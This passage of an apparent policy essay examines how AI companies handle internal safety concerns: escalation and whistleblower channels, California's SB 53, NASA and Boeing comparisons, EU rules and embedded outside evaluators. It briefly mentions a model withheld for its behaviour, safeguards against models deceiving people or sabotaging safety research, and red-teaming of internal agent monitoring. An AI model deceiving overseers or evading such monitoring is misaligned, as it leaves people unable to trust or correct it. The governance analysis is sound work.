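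Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström found this absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude followed once AI began improving itself, he calculated, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026) welcomed the direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step, and he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

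Both measures are voluntary. The delay came 20 days after Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, but Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. He presented the delay as an example of the rules he wants legislators to adopt. He could have started pretraining in November without breaking the policy. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

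Anthropic has shown that it can meet a goal it sets in advance. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October, after comparing the system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the method of comparison beforehand, so anyone can check whether it later made the goal easier to meet. It could do the same for the delay by publishing, before January, how much progress would be enough to start training.

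## How can a concern get past the managers who want to launch?

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations. An engineer who spotted something like this would normally tell her manager, and usually that is enough. But a manager with a launch date to meet can decide the problem is minor, and then neither the review committee nor the board will hear of it. An escalation right lets the engineer take her concern higher without her manager's permission.

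The value of the right to escalate a concern depends on who may use it, whether a manager can block it, who must respond and by when, whether the launch waits for the response, and what protects the person who raised the concern.

One bad rule can undermine the rest of a reporting process. Suppose an engineer finds, three weeks before a launch, that her team tested the filters on an old version of the model. If the company has 30 days to reply and the launch doesn't wait, she may not get an answer until nine days after the model's release. If a contractor ran the test and only employees may report concerns, the person who knows most about the mistake has no right to report it.

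### Two company policies and a state law

In 2024 OpenAI employees published a letter asking for anonymous channels that would reach the board and regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI's compliance team now runs an anonymous Integrity Line. Under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January, employees, interns and contractors can take concerns to that team at any time. They can also report to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company.

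OpenAI's policy treats misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, differently from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, has someone investigate, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the policy sets no deadline. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already handling it. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

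A fair reason for the difference is that an investigator can find out who falsified an invoice, but whether a model is safe enough is often a matter of judgement. However, OpenAI also lists failure to follow its *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern, and an investigator could establish whether staff ran a required test. This check would also let through a reckless decision by an executive who had all the information she needed.

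Anthropic's route is narrower but has firmer follow-up. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report possible breaches of that policy, anonymously if they like, and choose who receives the report. The choices must include an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member if the report is about the officer. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, write down its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

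The weakness is that staff can use this route only to report breaches of the policy. Since February the policy has left much more to the company's judgement, so fewer decisions can breach it. An employee who thinks a release is reckless has nothing to report if the right people approved the risk assessment. The officer also interprets the policy, so a complaint that he reads it too loosely may turn into a dispute about his own work.

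California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, adds rights that a company can't remove. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), large developers must give "covered employees" an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who reports gets monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

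| | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Employees, interns and contractors | Staff, for breaches of the policy | Covered employees; other employees for breaches of the law; not contractors |
| Can a manager block it? | No | No | No |
| Who must answer, and by when? | Compliance, with no deadline for safety concerns | The company, "promptly"; quarterly updates to the board | The company, with monthly updates; quarterly reports to directors |
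| Does the launch wait? | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |
| What protects the reporter? | A ban on retaliation | A ban on retaliation, and limits on non-disparagement clauses | The right to sue, with a favourable burden of proof |

All three stop a manager from suppressing a concern, but none requires the company to delay a launch until the concern is answered. Astra was released 27 days after OpenAI warned about it. If an employee had filed a concern on the day of the warning, her first monthly update under SB 53 would not have been due until after the release. If the quarterly report to directors was equally likely to fall on any day of the quarter, the chance that it would reach them within those 27 days was about 30 per cent (27 ÷ 91). The company could tell the directors sooner, but the law doesn't require it to.

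### Protection after the report

Even a sincere promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts usually leave management free to dismiss people. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably complain to their employer first, so this figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting.

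SB 53 puts an employee in a much stronger position in court. If she was dismissed, for example, she has to show that retaliation for her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

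LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds several gaps in the law. The term "covered employee" might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The law excludes the contractors companies often hire to attack their models and look for weaknesses. To report a danger that breaks no law, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Few engineers could estimate whether a danger meets that threshold. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but if someone identifies her, the law protects her only if she also had reasonable cause.

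The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, too small to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit. It is also unclear what a report to the authorities would achieve. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger breaks no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't specify whether "the attorney general" is California's or the federal one. But any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

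### NASA's formal dissent

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for NASA engineers, explains that NASA first planned to appoint special warrant holders, on the model of a US Navy submarine safety programme. NASA later settled on a system in which engineering and safety staff support each project but have their own funding and chain of command. A project manager who wants to skip a test therefore doesn't control the budget of the engineer who objects.

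The same chain of command handles formal dissents. Under NASA's (2020) handbook, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, along with their own positions, reasons and recommendations, and present these together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome can appeal as far as the head of NASA. A manager who overrules her has to explain why to her and to people higher up the chain.

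Writing down the agreed facts is especially useful because it narrows the dispute. In the earlier example, both sides would accept that the team tested an old version of the model, and the senior manager would only have to decide whether that matters. The manager also hears the objection directly from the person who holds it, rather than in a version edited by a director, which is what allegedly happened with Google's Bard.

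NASA's dissent procedure is slow if a dispute has to reach the head of the agency. At the Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineering chain has seven steps from a project's lead systems engineer to the head of NASA. At a week per step, a dissent filed three weeks before launch would be less than halfway up the chain by launch day. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing, but the procedure doesn't automatically stop work on the project.

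At the seminar, NASA also warned against "churn", which includes threatening a formal dissent to delay a decision and continuing to argue after losing. The warning is reasonable, because a project can't reopen every decision each week. But managers may find it hard to tell an engineer who has new evidence from one who can't accept losing.

It is hard to tell how often NASA's dissent procedure changes a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels in US government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using a channel led to change. Technical successes could easily go unnoticed, though, since fixing a fault in a spacecraft doesn't make news. POGO also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that must resolve it. NASA's procedure must resolve it, whereas OpenAI's process for safety concerns can end with a finding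 that the right people are already dealing with the matter.

### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees inspect and certify aircraft on its behalf. About 1,400 did this in 2021. They are supposed to use independent judgement, but Boeing pays them and needs their approval before it can deliver a plane. An AI company's reviewers are in a similar position, except that no regulator has appointed them.

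In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the congressional committees that investigated the 737 Max. Two of the planes later crashed because of a badly designed flight-control system. The survey doesn't connect the pressure to that design, but it shows that Boeing had evidence of the pressure and the fear of reporting it almost two years before the first crash.

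In a 2021 FAA survey, 35 per cent of the Boeing employees questioned raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The survey covered only 32 people, Fox Business reported in *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*, so even if the FAA had picked them at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. Employees who feel pressure also don't necessarily give in to it. One said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." The FAA proposed a penalty of $184,522 over alleged interference with the inspection of a 787-9 in 2020, but it found that the inspectors had done their job properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

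Congress told the FAA in 2020 to reduce such interference, and from 2022 the FAA required Boeing to report every allegation. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation (DOT OIG, 2024). After Boeing updated its manual in June 2023, it reported allegations within seven days but often left out details the FAA needed to judge them.

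The regulator, the FAA, then added its own delay. It had closed only 14 of 34 allegations, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days, so the average for all 34 will be at least 405. In 2023 the FAA had added a second layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which lengthened its internal time limit from 30 days to 75. An airline could have been flying passengers in a plane for a year before anyone decided whether Boeing had pressured its inspector.

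Changing the inspections themselves looks more promising. Boeing could once present a finished plane for final inspection at any time, which could leave inspectors too little time before delivery. The FAA took over these inspections for the 737 and 787 and required Boeing to schedule them. DOT OIG concluded that this minimised the potential for pressure. An AI company could similarly require product teams to book a review well before they announce a launch date. This would help even reviewers who are too afraid to file a complaint.

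The FAA didn't always use the complaints it collected. In August 2023 its managers began the process of returning final inspections to Boeing without knowing about the open investigations into undue pressure. The FAA later agreed to set measurable conditions for returning that authority by September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. Regular surveys could also show whether the pressure has eased. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that 60 per cent of those asked answered Boeing's 2019 survey, compared with a typical 30 to 40 per cent.

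### Letters and resignations in 2026

AI company staff have also taken their concerns outside their companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. No manager could have granted that request, so the letter is weak evidence that internal channels had failed. Signing as a group did protect the signatories, since a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of researchers.

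Less than seven weeks later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown too (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). The letter may have influenced them, but that summer's security incidents had given executives and staff the same reasons to worry.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (September 2026), reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. The two may therefore disagree more about whether a responsible person should stay than about the danger.

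By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI could cite the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, but Robinson could still be right. A company can act on an alarming test result while its staff are afraid to raise doubts that are harder to prove.

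A resignation alone doesn't show that an internal reporting channel failed. The right people may have heard the concern, answered it carefully and disagreed. Coxon objected to how both companies were behaving, and no procedure for disputed launches could have settled that. Robinson's complaint about culture is more relevant, since culture affects whether people use a reporting channel. But to judge the channel, an outsider would need to know whether he used it, who answered, and whether the answer dealt with his point.

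Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October. Departures can put pressure on companies that depend on scarce researchers, and people who leave can speak more freely. But the company also loses people who were willing to object. Suppose five members of a team would report a serious fault, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83 per cent, but this falls to 30 per cent if four of them leave. Those who leave also can no longer see the company's plans, as happened to Axon's former board members. Leaving therefore makes most sense for someone whose objections no longer change anything, or who objects to the company's whole strategy.

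### Making the launch wait

A company could add to these channels a rule that a launch waits until someone has answered the concern, but if any employee could trigger the rule, a large company might never launch anything. If each of 5,000 employees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a given launch, the chance of at least one objection would be 99 per cent.

The company could allow only objections that one of its reviewers considers serious to delay a launch, and require the objector to state the facts and reasons, as NASA does. An executive outside the product team would then have, say, five working days to answer in writing, and the launch would wait for her answer. A false alarm would delay the launch by a week at most. If the executive rejected the concern, her answer would go to the directors before the launch.

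From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about disclosures from covered employees, which will tell outsiders a little more than they know now. A low number of disclosures will be as hard to interpret as a research board's approval rate, since staff may be afraid to report. The report also won't count concerns that never leave the company.

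Companies could fill that gap without identifying anyone by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised, how many the company answered before launch, and how many led to a change. An outside body could ask staff the two questions from Boeing's 2016 survey every year and publish the results. The directors could also test the channel, much as GAO tested research ethics boards, by having a trusted engineer file a realistic concern and seeing how long it takes to reach them.

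## Can law and outside examiners make internal review binding?

An employee who reports that her company has broken its own safety rules needs someone outside the company with the power to act. Before 2026 it was unclear who that would be, because a safety framework was a promise to the public at large, which usually can't sue to enforce it.

A law can make a company's published framework enforceable by requiring the company to follow it. The company still writes the rules, but an official can ask a court to penalise a breach. This will affect a launch only if the official is likely to find out about the breach, can show that the framework's wording covers it, and can win a penalty large enough to deter the company.

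### California, the EU and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement, publish and comply with a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the law does not require a review committee, let alone one with a veto. A company could apparently comply by describing a process in which the chief executive reads the test results and decides alone, as long as it follows that process.

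Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules. The law firm Steptoe puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as foundational but limited, and asks whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risks.

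The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who should do what. Under its safety chapter, a company assigns four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks. The managers who run the risky work are responsible for the risks it creates. An executive who doesn't run research or product development supports and monitors those managers, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the whole system works. OpenAI's Appendix B, by contrast, leaves nearly everything to the chief executive.

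Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act, which binds Meta too. Following the Code is a convenient way to show compliance. A company with $60 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.8 billion, which is enough to change a launch decision.

California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it closer to California's law.

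| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Internal governance | Describe the company's practices and follow them | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Much as in California |
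| Enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A law that makes a company keep its own promises also gives its lawyers a reason to weaken them. Suppose one company promises to run four named tests on the final version of a model at least ten days before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Both run the same four tests nine days before release. Only the first company has broken the law, although it told the public far more, so its lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording the next year.

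SB 53 slightly limits a company's discretion over its framework. The framework must cover a list of subjects, and the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it complies. But if the framework only promises to do what is appropriate, a claim of compliance will rarely be false.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach its High threshold in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

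OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. The release depended on that clarification, but OpenAI published both on the same day.

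Nathan Calvin of Encode had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

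OpenAI's defence also cited the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, which had agreed that the model lacked this autonomy. Under SB 53, a company can therefore now use its internal reviewers' agreement as evidence that it followed its framework. This could strengthen the reviewers, because releasing a model against their advice would look bad in court, but it could also put more pressure on them to agree.

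The dispute shows how much unclear wording helps the company that wrote it. A legislature could reverse this by telling courts to interpret an ambiguous framework against the company, as they often interpret insurance policies against the insurer. SB 53 doesn't do this. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone was pursuing the complaint.

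### What OpenAI promised in its legal framework

In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. The Midas Project had relied on the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI now described as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The company didn't connect the new document with the complaint, and writing one document is a sensible way to deal with both California's and the EU's rules. But a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* is now harder to present as a breach of California law.

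In the new framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It will assess the framework at least once a year and decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds it has departed from the EU Code, it will write a plan to correct this. An official could easily check whether OpenAI had done the yearly assessment. The promise about residual risk matters much more, but OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable.

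The framework's top tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the Critical threshold that Astra crossed, but it lacks the halt clause. OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard or pause to any of the tiers. So California's attorney general probably could not have enforced the halt clause when the company restricted work on Astra in August. A court might disagree if it treated the two documents as one, or if OpenAI had misled the public about what it was doing.

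The section on responsibility in OpenAI's legal framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee severe risks. It refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for more about how OpenAI decides on releases. It is unclear whether that reference makes Appendix B part of the legal framework. If it doesn't, OpenAI could shrink the Safety Advisory Group's role without having to publish the change under SB 53.

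The Irish directors would also probably struggle to stop a release that the chief executive had approved in San Francisco. A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, and the public document describes no procedure for a disagreement between them and the parent. However, that document only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, and the full version may assign more duties to more people.

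OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. Astra went from warning to release in 27 days. OpenAI could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and tell the public afterwards, within the deadline SB 53 allows. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a change by the day the change takes effect.

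### A veto held by a board committee

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware constrain its decisions more than SB 53 does. Both attorneys general supervise charities in their states, and a charity controls OpenAI. In October 2025, they set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's new corporate structure.

Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This goes well beyond the power to "request delays" that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, described a few days later. The company's leaders can't remove this veto by rewriting a framework. Because it doesn't depend on a model crossing a threshold, it would also cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was its behaviour rather than its abilities.

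The attorneys general are the obvious people to enforce these agreements. An employee or a customer isn't a party to them and would probably have no right to sue. The agreements protect the committee's right to halt a release, but they can't make its members use it. The attorneys general would have a strong case if the chief executive released a model that the committee had halted, but a much weaker one if the committee had sat through a two-hour briefing, asked nothing and allowed a dangerous model to be released.

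### Examiners inside the companies

The attorneys general also need to know what happens inside a company before they can act. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Both companies had reason to involve outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

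The main argument for placing examiners inside the company is that external testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, which can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger may also depend on how well the company monitors the models it uses internally.

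Anthropic brought in six people from METR in October and gave them desks and equipment. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three study how AI models behave, while Goodfire specialises in analysing their internal workings.

| Examiner | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
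| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, with non-public evidence removed if Anthropic insists |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, with confidential information removed at OpenAI's request |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction |
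| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the published terms lets an examiner stop a model's training or release.

Anthropic has loosened its terms for METR. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic could veto publication entirely, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR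 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), these cover certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's terms are tighter, although they limit what it can redact. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this right to explain an essential part of the deal. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. An engineer's remark that a test was rushed might therefore never appear, though Apollo Research could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

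Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the original terms allow. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which could be among the more useful parts of its report.

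Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners but had not met Altman's promise, and he compared Goodfire's role to contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Safety researchers made a similar complaint about the programme as a whole in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, which may bring the programme closer to what Altman promised.

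### Can scrutiny work without a veto?

Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers change what companies publish. In May 2026, after reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

A more important disagreement followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. The review may have influenced the statement, since a company selling shares would not want to deny something its examiners thought plausible,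 but Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the disclosure anyway.

At OpenAI, scrutiny seems to have come closer to changing what the company does. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the system. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI another strong reason to do this, so the change can't be credited to METR alone. It was also a small change compared with cancelling a launch. There is no public case of an embedded examiner persuading a company to hold back a model it wanted to release.

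The earlier example of a chief executive who must sign her overrides gives a rough idea of what examiners could add. She launches unless there is a better than one-in-three chance that, if the model does serious harm, someone able to punish the company will read her statement. Suppose examiners have an 80 per cent chance of seeing the statement and, if they see it, a 50 per cent chance of publishing enough for a regulator to act on. The combined chance is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so she waits. If redactions cut the second figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 24 per cent, and she launches.

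In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the examiners could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. This is a fair concern in a report about how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but it could also justify removing almost anything interesting.

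The redactions apply to elected officials too. After the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about them, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The letter confirmed METR's main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

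OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly solves this problem. The Safety and Security Committee, which has a veto that Transluce lacks, will receive the complete findings, including findings that Transluce can't publish about internal models. Transluce can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. The public may never learn what the committee did with the findings, but its members will at least have information from an examiner who doesn't work for the managers who want to launch.

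### Friends, free computing and an open door

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls the comparison badly misleading. A bank supervisor works for the state and can invoke its powers, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also alleges that METR has indirect funding links with investors in Anthropic, but concedes that part of this is a guess.

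These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books. They don't prove that METR's findings are too lenient, and Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. METR's public disagreement about the threshold is some evidence of independence. But it is fairly easy to disagree about a threshold that doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and outsiders have to take METR's more reassuring conclusion, that the risk was low, largely on trust.

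*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers the best answer to the worry about capture. If examiners publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge whether they did the work properly, and a company gains less from choosing friendly examiners. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks readers of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers can't do that with a report from which Anthropic has removed most of the best evidence. Her remedy is least effective for the most thorough examinations, because their evidence includes the most secrets.

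The small number of outside examiners is also a problem. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. Six examiners can study a few questions well, but they can't watch every training run or sit in on every launch meeting. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by giving each team a narrow task, but then no team may be responsible for finding a serious failure elsewhere in the company.

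All of these arrangements depend on the company's continued consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so it could let all four placements lapse without breaching that document. A company could make its examiners harder to remove by promising them access in the framework it publishes under SB 53. It could still amend the framework, but would have to publish the change and explain why.

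## Which features of risk committees go with lower risk in measured data?

American banks are the best source of data on whether internal reviewers reduce risk. There are many of them, they organise risk oversight in similar ways, and the listed ones have to disclose much of it. Their failures also show up as bad loans and falling share prices, so researchers can compare these losses at banks with strong reviewers and banks with weak ones.

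Large banks usually have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the business. Many also have a board risk committee, made up of directors who check whether the bank's limits, measurements and procedures are sound. The officer works at the bank every day, while the committee may meet only five or six times a year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is somewhat like a chief risk officer, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is somewhat like a board risk committee.

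### Rank, pay and experience

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured how much standing these people had at 72 listed US companies that own banks and that together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They collected six facts from company filings for each bank and year from 1994 to 2009.

| Fact about the bank | Average across banks and years |
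|---|---|
| It has a chief risk officer | 81% |
| The officer ranks as an executive | 40% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

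The risk management index combines the six measures using a statistical method that sets their weights from the data, rather than from a judgment about whether pay matters more than meetings. Pay is partly estimated, because companies disclose it only for their five best-paid executives.

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent. When they compared each bank with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 13.2 per cent less tail risk the following year. For a bank worth $10 billion, the average loss on a bad day would fall from $470 million to about $408 million. Comparing banks with one another gave a smaller reduction of 5.4 per cent.

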